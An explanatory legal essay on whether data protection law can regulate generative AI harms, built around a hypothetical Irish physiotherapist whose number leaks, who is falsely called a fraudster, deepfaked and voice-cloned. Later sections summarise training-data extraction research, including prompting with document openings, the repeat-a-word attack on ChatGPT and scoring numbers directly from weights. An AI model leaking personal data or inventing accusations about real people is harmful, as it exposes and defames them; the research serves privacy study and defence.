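# Can data protection law carry the weight of regulating generative AI harms?

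## What data protection law governs and what generative AI does to people

Data protection law governs how organisations may collect, use, keep and disclose information about identifiable people. Lawyers in Canada and the United States usually call it privacy law. Most of it is older than generative AI, which consists of computer models that produce new text, images, sound or video on request. Its drafters had customer files, patient records and web tracking in mind.

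Regulators have applied data protection law to generative AI. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened a case against OpenAI in 2023 and temporarily banned its chatbot, ChatGPT, nationwide. The Polish authority also began an investigation and German authorities requested information, according to *Generative AI and data protection* (Ruschemeier, 2025), which concludes that data protection authorities already act as AI regulators. Whether data protection law suits that job is disputed, and much of the dispute is about what the models do with information about people and what the statutes cover.

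### How developers build a model and how it produces an answer

Ruschemeier divides the life of a generative model into three steps: a company collects data, trains a model on them, and applies the model to users' requests. The division matters legally because each step can be a separate use of personal information that needs its own justification.

Developers, the companies that train the models, collect data mostly by scraping, which means running software that copies pages from a very large number of websites. They keep the words for a text model, pictures with their captions for an image model, and recordings, often with transcripts, for a voice model. The software also copies names, dates of birth and contact details because web pages are full of them, and at this scale nobody can reliably separate the personal material from the rest. Outsiders can seldom check what the training collections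 contain because, as G'sell (2025) points out in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, developers disclose little about them.

A model is a huge table of numbers, which are more or less random at the start. To train a text model, a program feeds it a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The program then shifts the numbers slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For many image models, the program instead adds random noise to a picture and adjusts the numbers until the model can remove the noise with the caption as a guide. Voice models learn how written words relate to the sound of people speaking them. When training ends, the developer can put the scraped data aside. The resulting file of numbers contains no web pages as such,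 although a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, which researchers call memorization.

A user then types a request, called the prompt. A text model calculates probabilities for the next fragment of text, picks one partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model does not look up facts during this process. Many chatbots now also search the web and add the results to the prompt, but they still generate the answer through the same calculation. A model can therefore give an invented telephone number as fluently as a real one. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

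Image and voice tools raise a further legal issue because a person's likeness can enter the system at the moment of use, even if no picture or recording of that person was in the training data. An image model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt, and many tools also let the user supply a photograph to work from. A voice-cloning tool takes a short recording and a text, and returns the text spoken in a voice that resembles the one in the recording.

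### The terms of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018, and its terms are now widely used outside the EU. Article 4(1) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person may be identified directly by name, or indirectly by a number, a location, an online identifier or some feature of their body or social identity. The European Commission lists a company's registration number, a general "info@" address and anonymised data as examples of what is not personal data.

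False information can be personal data. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a training chapter for data protection professionals, explains that one first asks whether information relates to an identifiable person, and that the accuracy requirement applies only if it does. A slander that a chatbot generates about a named individual is therefore personal data.

Under Article 4(2), processing covers practically anything one can do with personal data, from collecting and storing it to altering, disclosing or erasing it. Scraping a page with a name on it qualifies, and so does generating a sentence about a real person. Lawyers and regulators disagree about the stage in between, particularly about whether a stored, trained model still contains personal data.

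The controller is whoever "determines the purposes and means" of the processing, alone or together with others (Article 4(7)), and it has most of the duties. For training, that is probably the developer. But a hospital or shop that builds a chatbot on someone else's model has duties of its own, and *Data Protection and Large Language Models* describes an awkward split in which the developer can change the model but does not know how each customer uses it, and the customer who does know cannot change it. The GDPR may not apply to private individuals at all, because Article 2(2)(c) exempts purely personal or household activity.

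A controller needs a lawful basis for everything it does with personal data. Article 6(1) lists six: consent, performance of a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. A developer can hardly ask everyone who appears on the web for consent, so the debate over scraping is about legitimate interests. A controller can rely on that basis only if the interest is legitimate, the processing is necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

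The rules are stricter for some information. Article 9 prohibits processing special-category data unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as explicit consent or people having manifestly made the data public themselves. The category covers data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; genetic data; data on health, sex life or sexual orientation; and biometric data processed to identify someone uniquely. Article 10 separately allows data on criminal convictions to be processed only under the control of official authority or where the law specifically authorises it.

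### Europe, Canada and the United States

The GDPR is a single code for nearly all uses of personal data in the public and private sectors. Under its core principles, set out in Article 5, controllers must have a specified purpose and keep to it, use no more data than they need, keep the data accurate and secure, delete them in time, and be able to prove all this. Individuals can demand a copy of their data (Article 15), the correction of errors (Article 16) and, on certain grounds, erasure (Article 17), and the controller normally has a month to respond. The regulation also covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it. Each country has a supervisory authority that hears complaints and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In cross-border cases, the authority in the country where the company has its main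 EU establishment takes the lead (the "one-stop-shop").

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, may change this text. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they would keep the present definition of personal data rather than adopt the Commission's narrower one. They also back a new article that would expressly allow companies to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. None of this is law yet, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the European Parliament to settle its own position only in February 2027.

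Canada's federal privacy statute for the private sector is the *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (PIPEDA, 2000). It applies to organisations that handle "information about an identifiable individual" in the course of commercial activity, and its main requirement is consent. Consent is valid only if people could reasonably be expected to understand what they are agreeing to. The exception for publicly available information is narrow, covering only the kinds specified in regulations. Even with consent, an organisation may act only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Enforcement is milder than in Europe. The Privacy Commissioner investigates a complaint and issues findings and recommendations. The complainant can then go to the Federal Court, which can order changes and award damages, including for humiliation. Quebec, Alberta and British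 Columbia have their own statutes, and Fraser notes in *Global Data Privacy Guide* that these replace PIPEDA for most businesses there.

Bill C-36, which would replace PIPEDA, has been before the Canadian Parliament since the government introduced it on 15 June 2026 (Parliament of Canada, *C-36*, 2026). The law firm Fasken (2026) says the bill largely codifies existing principles, with wider exceptions to consent, for instance for training AI models on publicly accessible information. In late November, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada still described PIPEDA as the federal law in this field (*Privacy Commissioner of Canada appears before Standing Committee on Access to Information*, 2026).

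The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy statute, but many states have passed their own. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) counted 24 states with general consumer privacy laws by June 2026, up from 20 at the start of the year. It says most of these laws are converging on a common model, whereas the law firm Mayer Brown's *state privacy law tracker* stresses how much they differ in scope, enforcement and legal standard. Most leave enforcement to the state's attorney general and exempt much publicly available information, which is a large exemption for scraped data. The laws also change quickly. In 2026, Connecticut added provisions on facial recognition and New Jersey barred everyone, regardless of size, from selling sensitive data, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). There are also narrower state laws, the best known of which is Illinois's Biometric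 Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA). It requires written consent before a company collects certain body measurements, and it lets individuals sue. Every state also has a data breach statute.

### Three legal tools and the problems behind them

From these systems regulators and claimants have drawn three tools against generative AI.

The broadest set of rules covers personal data in general: lawful basis, purpose, accuracy, access and erasure. The European version dates back to a 1995 directive, when the typical problem was an organisation holding a file on someone. The person might not know that the file existed, what was in it or who else had a copy. The remedy was to give individuals some control over the file. Ruschemeier points out that this assumes each operation and the data it involves can be identified. Canada's drafters also had a commercial aim. PIPEDA's long title begins with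 the support and promotion of electronic commerce, and its purpose clause recognises both the individual's right of privacy and the needs of organisations.

Biometric consent rules came from a more specific worry about data that people cannot replace. When Illinois passed BIPA, companies were testing fingerprint payment in grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. Legislators reasoned that people can get a new social security number if theirs leaks but cannot get a new fingerprint, so they required consent before collection. Such laws cover biometric measurements, a narrower class than photographs and recordings in general.

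Breach notification follows a security failure, typically a stolen customer database or a lost laptop. California's statute, in force since 2003, was the first in the United States. The duty to notify does little to prevent the loss, but is meant to let people protect themselves afterwards. PIPEDA requires the notice to contain enough information for recipients to understand what the breach means for them and take steps that might reduce the harm. In practice, that means cancelling a card, changing a password, or watching a credit record. Under both the GDPR and PIPEDA, a failure of security is part of the legal test for a breach.

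### Four things that happen to one person

In this hypothetical example, a physiotherapist called Marian runs a small practice in Cork, Ireland. Because the law depends on her address, we can also move her to Toronto, where PIPEDA applies, or Chicago, where BIPA applies, without changing the other facts.

Years ago Marian organised a charity run and put her private mobile number on the event's web page. The page is gone, but a scraper had already copied it, and the copy went into the training data of a large language model. When a user asks the model how to reach Marian, it gives her correct number. The user meant no harm, and no one obtained the number by hacking.

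Some months later, a landlord considering her for a flat asks a chatbot who she is. The chatbot gets her profession and town right but adds that a court convicted her of insurance fraud in 2014. There was no trial, and no page in the training data mentions one. Real people have had similar experiences. G'sell describes a law professor who discovered that ChatGPT had made up a sexual harassment case and named him among the accused. G'sell also describes a complaint to the Norwegian authority alleging that the chatbot accused someone of murdering two of his children and trying to kill the third.

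In the phone number and conviction cases, a user asks an innocent question and the developer's model produces the harmful words. The deepfake and the cloned voice start with someone who sets out to misuse Marian's likeness and supplies it to the tool.

A stranger copies her portrait from the practice's website, uploads it to an image tool and asks for a sexual picture. The resulting deepfake joins her recognisable face to a body that is not hers. He posts it on a forum, where a patient sees it. At least three other parties, possibly in three different countries, contributed: the developer of the image model, the company that offers the tool, and the forum that hosts the picture.

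Then a fraudster finds a podcast in which Marian talks about back pain. He uploads half a minute of it to a voice-cloning service and calls her father. A voice that sounds like hers says she has had an accident and needs money immediately, and her father transfers €9,000. The fraud uses Marian's voice to take money from her father. The recording was public, and the service worked as its makers intended.

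## Three answers to whether the law is enough

Lawyers, regulators and campaigners give roughly three answers to whether data protection law can deal with what happened to Marian. The most confident answer is that the law already covers the leaked phone number, the invented conviction and the misuse of her face and voice, and that regulators mainly lack the power to enforce it. Critics reply that a law about handling data is the wrong tool when the harm comes from what somebody reads, sees or hears. A middle position would keep data protection law for collection, security and stored chats, and leave likeness, intimate images and false statements to laws written for them. Few people hold any of these views without qualification, and some have made arguments that support more than one.

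### The law applies and regulators need more power

Those who think the law already reaches these harms begin with its definitions. The GDPR defines personal data without referring to any particular technology, and recital 15 says protection should not depend on the techniques a company uses. On this view, a language model is another such technique, like a customer database or a tracking cookie.

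The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's supervisory authorities, took this position on scraping in July 2026. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, apply the GDPR wherever a private company extracts, cleans, structures or stores personal data while building a training set. The EDPB concedes that compliance "can be challenging", and its examples cover most of the regulation: finding a lawful basis, informing people, sticking to a purpose, collecting no more data than necessary and keeping it accurate. It still holds developers to accountability, the duty to prove that they comply, though it writes that it is "not obvious" how they can do this for a collection whose exact contents they do not know.

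In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb applies the same reasoning to false statements. The Austrian organisation files data protection complaints, in this case for the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT described as a child murderer. Its lawyers argue that the duty of accuracy covers data a company produces about people, and that a small notice about possible mistakes does not satisfy it. They also reject the usual technical fix, a filter that stops a false statement from appearing, because the GDPR "applies to internal data just as much as to shared data".

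Her colleague Maartje de Graaf had gone further a year earlier, when noyb complained about a wrong date of birth. In remarks published by Dataconomy (2024), she said that nobody should use a system to generate data about individuals if it cannot give accurate and transparent results. Taken literally, that would stop chatbots from answering many questions about people. Like noyb, the law's critics think that strict application would rule out much of what the models do, but they would change the law rather than the chatbots.

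Another argument for data protection law is that it can apply before harm occurs. A person can sue for defamation only after someone has published the lie, whereas several data protection duties apply before a product reaches anyone. The GDPR requires companies to build safeguards into a system's design (Article 25) and to assess high-risk processing in advance (Article 35). In February 2026, 61 authorities from around the world signed a joint statement applying the same approach to tools that make realistic images of real people. According to the EDPB's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*, they expect robust safeguards from the outset, openness about how the systems work, accessible help for the people depicted and attention to the particular risks to children. Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, took a similar view in June, when he found that X Corp. and xAI had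 broken PIPEDA by launching the image generator of their chatbot Grok without appropriate safeguards. The companies added protections later, but he said in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot* (2026) that these should have been in place from the start.

Dufresne is also the clearest advocate of stronger enforcement. After four Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had initially trained ChatGPT unlawfully, he said in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation* (2026) that the current laws apply to AI but that Canada needs to modernise them. "There's no ability to impose an order," he said after the Grok findings, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*.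 He cannot impose a fine either, and he called this "a major gap" that may discourage compliance. He wants fines, binding orders, and a legal duty to practise privacy by design and to assess high-risk activities beforehand.

Bill C-36 contains much of this. But as Dufresne noted in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026), it would move responsibility for private-sector privacy from his office to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which would have the new powers to issue orders and penalties.

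The diagnosis fits Canada better than Europe. Even in Canada, findings alone have some effect, since OpenAI and xAI both made commitments to a commissioner who could not compel them, although the Grok images were already circulating by then. European authorities can already impose large fines but have difficulty using that power, and an Italian court has annulled the fine that the Garante imposed on OpenAI. Larger penalties might not change much. Solove (2025) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* that the rewards for building a successful AI system are so high that they often overwhelm enforcement and encourage companies to take risks unchecked.

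The United States has less law to enforce. Duffourc, Gerke and Kollnig, who compare American and European rules on personal data in generative AI, describe federal statutes that each cover a particular kind of record. HIPAA, the health privacy statute, binds healthcare providers, insurers and their business associates. It would not bind a chatbot company that had scraped a patient's blog. The broadest federal tool is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices and does not exempt those involving publicly available data. If Marian lived in Chicago, a claim that existing law already covers her problems would have to rest largely on that section and on state law.

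There is a practical reason to use data protection law even where it fits poorly. In countries without an AI statute, it is often the only legislation that constrains the technology, as Privacy International points out in *Collateral Damage*, its 2026 piece about Grok. The campaign group supports the investigations but does not assume they will succeed. It sees them as a test of whether data protection law can restrain generative AI, and accepts that the law may have to adapt.

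### The wrong instrument

Some objections to data protection law are about who should decide. Solove quotes Eric Goldman, another American law professor, who complained in 2023 about the spread of privacy law through internet policy: "We don't want privacy experts making policy decisions about topics outside their swimlanes." Goldman expects them to make serious errors there. In Marian's case, a data protection authority could end up ruling on defamation, fraud and sexual abuse, which courts and police have their own rules and experience in handling.

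Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, objects to regulating data by type. Many privacy laws give extra protection to listed categories, as Article 9 of the GDPR does. Solove argues that the lists are arbitrary and their boundaries unclear, and that software can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones, as when a shopping history reveals a pregnancy. Many laws also treat data that permit such inferences as sensitive, which makes nearly all data sensitive and means most organisations break the law every day. Solove concludes that a regulator learns nothing useful from the data alone and should scale protection to the harm and risk of each use.

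Whether Marian's portrait causes harm depends on how it is used. On the practice's website it helps patients recognise her, but someone can turn the same file into a sexual deepfake with an image tool. Under European law, the balancing test for legitimate interests and the duty to assess risky processing in advance already depend on how data is used. Solove's criticism therefore applies more strongly to Article 9 than to the rest of the GDPR.

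Nadezhda Purtova and Bryce Newell go further in *Against Data Fixation* (2025), arguing that data are often the wrong target because rules about data do not match the way the harm is caused. Some harms work through the meaning of information and others arise regardless of it, and the two need different treatment. The invented conviction clearly works through meaning, since Marian loses the flat because the landlord reads it and believes it. Rules on how a company collects and stores text affect that process only indirectly.

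Other objections concern individual rights. Access, correction and erasure suit a filing system in which a clerk can look up a name. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model need not store a fact about someone as a separate record with an address, so it is unclear how a developer could find, correct or completely delete it. Solove and Hartzog (2024) doubt the whole strategy of individual control. Introducing their essay on Franz Kafka and AI, Solove wrote that Kafka portrays the powerless individual yet suggests that empowering the individual is not the answer. They want the law to build social structures that keep the collection and use of data in check. These objections weigh against making access and erasure the centre of the law, but they don't affect the duties companies have whether or not anyone complains, which are the duties Dufresne and the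 EDPB mostly rely on.

KC and colleagues also describe a kind of harm that could occur even if every company obeyed the law. They call it compositional, and define it by three conditions. Each step in a chain of events is lawful in itself. Each step is necessary for the harm to occur. The chain as a whole carries information out of the setting in which a person shared it, against the norms of that setting, with a real effect on the person.

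In their example, national law allows a cancer survivor to keep a past diagnosis from insurers. The survivor has switched on a chatbot's memory feature and tells the chatbot that they fear the cancer will return. Later, the survivor asks the chatbot for help with an insurance questionnaire. Its draft doesn't mention cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software, which has access only to the form and not to the chatbot, puts the applicant in a higher risk class. An inspector who looked at either company alone would find nothing wrong.

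Much depends on the assumption that every step was lawful. The GDPR's purpose limitation rule forbids companies to reuse personal data for incompatible purposes, and a lawyer could argue that drafting an insurance form from a conversation about fear of cancer is such a reuse. One step would then be unlawful, and existing law could address it. KC and colleagues accept that purpose limitation covers part of the problem, though they think a legal "purpose" is a cruder notion than a social setting with its own norms. They would keep data protection law but extend it to cover the memorization, extraction, inference and transfer of information, instead of concentrating on the moment of disclosure.

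The best-known objection concerns the law's scope and predates ChatGPT. In *The law of everything*, Purtova (2018) examined the definition of personal data, which covers information relating to a person whom somebody could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. Identification gets easier as technology improves, so data that are anonymous when a company collects them can become personal later without changing. The requirement that information relate to a person is also broad, because its purpose or its effect on someone can be enough. Purtova's examples include the weather, waste water and exam scripts. She argued that almost any information will be personal once sensors turn everything into data and software bases decisions on those data.

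In 2007 the Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body of European data protection authorities, wanted a definition of personal data broad enough to "anticipate evolutions" in technology, but warned against stretching the rules to situations for which legislators had not designed them. Purtova thought that the stretching would happen anyway, and that the GDPR would then impose its full set of duties on everything. She retold a story by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller in which a king makes it a crime to cough or sneeze in his presence and his subjects threaten to disregard the law. She feared that people would disregard data protection law too.

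The situation she predicted seems to have arrived early with generative models. A developer that copies much of the public web holds data on an enormous number of people. In principle, it must inform each of them, give them access to their data and keep that data accurate, and it needs an Article 9 exception for anything about their health or politics. If it had to meet all these requirements strictly for every page, it could hardly train the model.

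*Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the 'Law of Everything'* (2023), a commentary on Purtova's theory, disputes the forecast, arguing that the concept of personal data is broad but has limits. The EDPB's draft guidelines offer a more practical reply, that the duties are flexible. A developer need not contact everyone whose details it has scraped if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, although companies outside archiving, research and statistics should not routinely rely on this exception. For sensitive data, the EDPB looks to *GC and Others*, a 2019 case in which the EU's Court of Justice applied the prohibition on processing such data to a search engine operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Developers may be able to use that reasoning if they take measures against both collecting and spreading sensitive data.

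The comparison with search engines helps the law's defenders, since search engines also copy a large part of the web and European law has not shut them down. But the EDPB limits the relief to "incidental and residual" collection and requires a case-by-case analysis. A developer whose crawler follows every link it finds may struggle to show that the sensitive data it collects is residual. Critics can also question how much of the statute still applies if it works only where authorities relax it.

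One way to reduce excessive scope is to narrow the definition of personal data, as the European Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, strongly urged legislators to reject the change, saying it would seriously weaken individual protection (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The member states have since sided with them. Purtova also welcomed the broad definition for the time being, and proposed that in future all data processing should trigger some protection, with duties that vary in intensity. She therefore disagrees with the regulators less than her title suggests. They are already adjusting the duties case by case through interpretation, while she thought the law would need to be redesigned.

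Solove reaches a similar conclusion. He finds that existing privacy law "falls far short" of solving the problems AI creates, but believes a well-designed privacy law would help a great deal. He also warns against treating AI as so exceptional that it needs entirely separate rules, because most of the privacy problems it raises are variations on old ones.

### Dividing the work

If data protection law suits some of Marian's problems but not others, legislators could divide the problems between it and other laws. Data protection law would govern what companies collect, how they secure it and what they keep of people's chatbot conversations. Laws on likeness, intimate images and defamation would cover what a model produces or what a user does with it. The scholars and officials closest to this position each argue for only part of it.

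KC and colleagues give a reason for the data protection half by distinguishing two things that people call a chatbot's memory. One is what a model has absorbed in training, where nobody can look up an entry. The other is a feature that saves what users type and feeds it into later conversations. The traditional rights work for this second kind, because a company can open the store, show a user what is in it and delete a line, much as it could with a customer file in 1995. Data protection law fits impersonation much less well. Duffourc and colleagues list four harms that using personal data in generative AI can cause: disclosure to a wide audience, profiling, false information and a reduced ability to keep one's data private. A stranger's deepfake of Marian is not really any of these, unless the picture counts as false information.

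The best argument for the other half comes from *Against Data Fixation*. Purtova and Newell contend that when lawyers frame every digital problem as a data problem, they hold back the modernisation of older fields such as consumer and labour law. The same might be true of defamation law. A court that can treat Marian's invented conviction as inaccurate personal data has less reason to work out what care a chatbot company owes to the people its product describes.

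Governments have not behaved quite as this argument would suggest. At least for sexual images, the data protection cases did not keep them from acting through other laws. Privacy International recounts that in 2026, while data protection authorities were investigating Grok, the United Kingdom moved to criminalise some AI-made intimate images and considered banning "nudify" apps, and the European Commission opened a separate case against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Canada's government introduced a bill with new requirements for social media and chatbot services the day before Dufresne published his Grok findings, and he welcomed the bill.

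These officials, though, are adding laws to work alongside data protection law, not to take over part of its role. Dufresne welcomed an online safety bill and applied privacy law to deepfakes in the same statement. Bill C-36 would put digital safety and data protection under one commission. In *A Regulatory Roadmap to AI and Privacy*, Solove likewise wants policymakers to repair privacy law while they pass new statutes. He compares laws aimed only at AI to weeding without digging up the roots. None of these positions implies that data protection law should stop applying to what models produce.

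A strict division would have some advantages. A statute on intimate images can name the wrongful act and apply to the man who uploaded Marian's portrait, whom the GDPR's household exemption might protect as long as he kept the result to himself. It does not depend on whether a face in a photograph is biometric data or who the controller was. But laws that punish a finished act would not require safeguards beforehand unless legislators added that duty, and people in countries with no such statutes would lose the only law they have. The leaked phone number is also hard to place in either half. It is an output, but it is true, contains nothing indecent and imitates nobody, so it would presumably stay under data protection law, along with the problem of finding it inside the model.

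### Seven questions on which the answers depend

Much of the disagreement comes down to narrower questions of fact and law, on which there is now evidence from regulators, courts and laboratories.

1. Does a trained model contain personal data? noyb's complaint about falsehoods that remain inside ChatGPT assumes that it does. Hamburg's data protection authority takes the view that a language model stores none, which would confine the law to the training data and the answers.

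2. Do limits on training data prevent later harm? Less scraping might have kept Marian's mobile number out of the model. It would have made no difference to the stranger and the fraudster, who brought their own material.

3. Can a developer correct or delete what a model says about a person? If the techniques do not work, the rights to correction and erasure mean little for models, and a regulator who insists on them arrives at de Graaf's conclusion that chatbots should not generate data about individuals.

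4. Who answers for a sexual deepfake? Those who rely on data protection law look mainly to the companies behind the tool and the platform, while a criminal statute usually starts with the user.

5. Do biometric consent laws cover cloned faces and voices? Illinois's BIPA lets claimants sue without waiting for a regulator, but only if the body measurements it covers include what an image or voice tool takes from a portrait or a podcast.

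6. Is it a data breach when a model leaks a phone number or imitates someone? The legal test looks for a failure of security, and nobody broke into anything in Marian's case.

7. What have regulators been able to enforce against developers? Dufresne's case for new powers assumes that fines and orders would change how companies build their products. If courts annul the fines, or developers cannot carry out the orders, those powers will achieve less than he hopes.

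## Whether a trained model contains personal data

When the chatbot gave out Marian's mobile number, the charity run's web page had been gone for years, and the developer may have set aside its scraped copy. Only the trained model was still in use. If the model contains her number, everyone who holds a copy of it holds personal data about her and may owe her duties. Otherwise, European law applies to the training data and the chatbot's answers but not to the model itself.

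Computer scientists know a good deal about when a model will reproduce a detail like this, but lawyers disagree about whether reproducing it shows that the model contained it.

### How a phone number survives training

Training adjusts a model's numbers, called weights or parameters, to make each next token (a word or part of a word) more probable. Most of these adjustments reinforce one another, because thousands of pages about physiotherapists use similar phrases. No other page helps to predict Marian's number, so the program can make those digits more probable only by fitting the weights to that one sequence, and later pages partly undo the adjustment. But if the page is repeated many times, the adjustments accumulate, and the digits may become the most likely continuation of the words before them.

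Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this with a controlled experiment in *HUBBLE*. They trained eight models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens of English text. Half of the models also received extra passages, including fictional biographies that gave a birthday, an email address and a university. The team randomly assigned how often each passage appeared, from 0 to 256 times, so that they could separate the effect of repetition from differences in how easy the texts were to learn. The added passages were only 0.08% of the 100-billion-token training set.

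Repetition increased memorization, and the larger models needed fewer repeats. The same number of repeats led to less memorization in a training collection of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. In a set of smaller models, memorization of passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while passages from the last quarter were memorized especially well.

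With the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller collection, an attacker who had the rest of a person's biography could work out a missing detail almost every time after just 16 repeats. An attacker with only a name did much worse. The team could also recover details from a model trained on reworded biographies, so deleting identical copies from a training collection probably does not remove the whole risk.

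Marian's page may have appeared only once or twice, and commercial training collections are far larger than these. Wei and colleagues put the collection for Meta's Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens, 30 times the size of their larger one. That lowers the chance that a model memorized her number, although commercial models are also often much bigger.

The amount of information about someone on the web also makes a difference. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, built a test called WikiMem and used it on 200 people with entries in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. Half had a large web presence and half a small one. The study tested 15 models, ranging from 410 million to 70 billion parameters, and its main results cover nine of them. For each person, Staufer took five facts, such as occupation and place of birth, and phrased each in eleven ways. He then compared the probability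 a model gave to the true statement with the probabilities it gave to 100 false ones. He corrected for what the model would predict about an unnamed person and about people with similar-looking names, so that guessing French citizenship from a French-sounding name would not count as knowing it.

On a strict count, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorized 38.8% of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4% of those about the others. When one successful phrasing was enough to count a fact as memorized, the figure for the well-known group rose above 80%. Staufer suggests that this lenient count may suit the GDPR better, because one foreseeable way of retrieving a fact can make it accessible. Larger models did not always memorize more facts, but they tended to favour memorized facts more strongly. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had memorized nothing about 46 of the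 100 lesser-known people, and Staufer suspects that its developer had filtered the training data or removed duplicates.

The study shows that ordinary chatbot-sized models hold recoverable facts about named people who are not celebrities. But even the lesser-known people in the study have Wikidata entries, and Marian presumably has none. The study also did not test phone numbers.

### What models reproduce without an attack

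Most research on extraction examines what a determined attacker can obtain. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues sampled text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found passages copied from its training data, including personal details. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually stopped and produced other text, including training data. Both attacks proved that extraction was possible, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a user simply asks how to contact a physiotherapist.

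Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared attacks with more innocent use. They chose three models whose complete training data are public, so that software could search the data for every passage the models produced. In the attack, they gave a model the first 50 tokens of a training document and let it continue. In the other settings, they gave it an everyday sentence, a sentence on a subject close to the training data, a single common word, or nothing. They generated 200,000 texts.

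A text counted as a long copy if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with a training document. The ranges below cover four pairings of a model with a training collection.

| What the model received | Texts containing a long copy |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentence close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| Start of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

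Ordinary sentences led to far less copying than the attack did. The figure was high for models given no prompt, but most of that material was software licences, code and other boilerplate that appears repeatedly on the web. Some of it was not boilerplate, and in two of the four pairings, passages that occurred only once in the training collection turned up about as often without a prompt as under attack.

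These results do not apply directly to Marian's case. A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so it would never count as a long copy on its own. The three models also had not had the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and Barmina and colleagues warn against applying the results to models that have.

### From one answer to a thousand

The chance of a leak also depends on how often people ask. If one query reveals Marian's number with probability *p*, then *n* independent queries all fail to reveal it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at least one reveals it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

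| Chance per query | After 1,000 queries | After 1,000,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 63% | practically certain |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.1% | about 63% |

A developer who tests a model with a thousand questions could easily miss a leak that a million users would find. But only an attacker is likely to ask about Marian a million times, and the formula leaves out two important factors.

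Real queries are not independent draws with the same leak probability *p*. In Barmina and colleagues' attack, ten independent tries at the measured rates should have produced at least one long copy for 61 to 77% of the prompts, but the actual share was 21 to 36%. Some prompts produced copies repeatedly, while many never did. An average leak rate therefore overstates the risk for most people and understates it for a few.

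The other is that someone has to recognise the right answer. An Irish mobile number has seven digits after the network prefix, so a blind guess with the correct prefix is right once in ten million tries. A model that gives Marian's number once in a million answers is only ten times better than guessing, and the person collecting the answers would have to try a great many wrong numbers. At one in a thousand, the model is ten thousand times better, and her number may well stand out because it recurs. A sensible test has to compare a model's answers with chance, as Staufer's does.

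Anyone who has the weights can calculate the probability of a particular number directly, without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. They pay no fee per query and face no filter.

### Stored data or a new calculation

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) makes the fullest argument that language models contain no personal data. A model breaks the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights reflect, among much else, that "ller" often follows "Mü". The Commissioner regards this as a pattern in the German language, not information about any particular Mia Müller. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but the Commissioner argues that these point to a particular person or something belonging to one, unlike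 word fragments and the relations between them. On this view, nothing in a model relates to a person, so it fails the legal definition of personal data regardless of whether anyone is identifiable.

In response to the extraction experiments, Hamburg argues that a model's output may match its training data by coincidence. To rule that out, an attacker must compare the output with the training data, which developers rarely publish. Under the Court's case law, a means of identification does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate time, money and labour. Hamburg thinks both exclusions may apply to extraction attacks. It says that breaking through a developer's safeguards could be a crime in Germany, and notes that the $200 reported for the 2023 attack on ChatGPT covered only the queries, not the expertise, the working time or the comparison with nine terabytes of data.

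The argument from fragments would also imply that Marian's number isn't personal data when written on paper, since its digits mean nothing individually. Hamburg could reply that paper fixes the order of the digits, whereas a model only assigns probabilities. That reply is persuasive for a detail that appears once in a million answers. It is much less persuasive for the biographies in the Hubble experiment, where the missing detail came out almost every time, because the weights then fix the order of the tokens almost as firmly as writing them down would.

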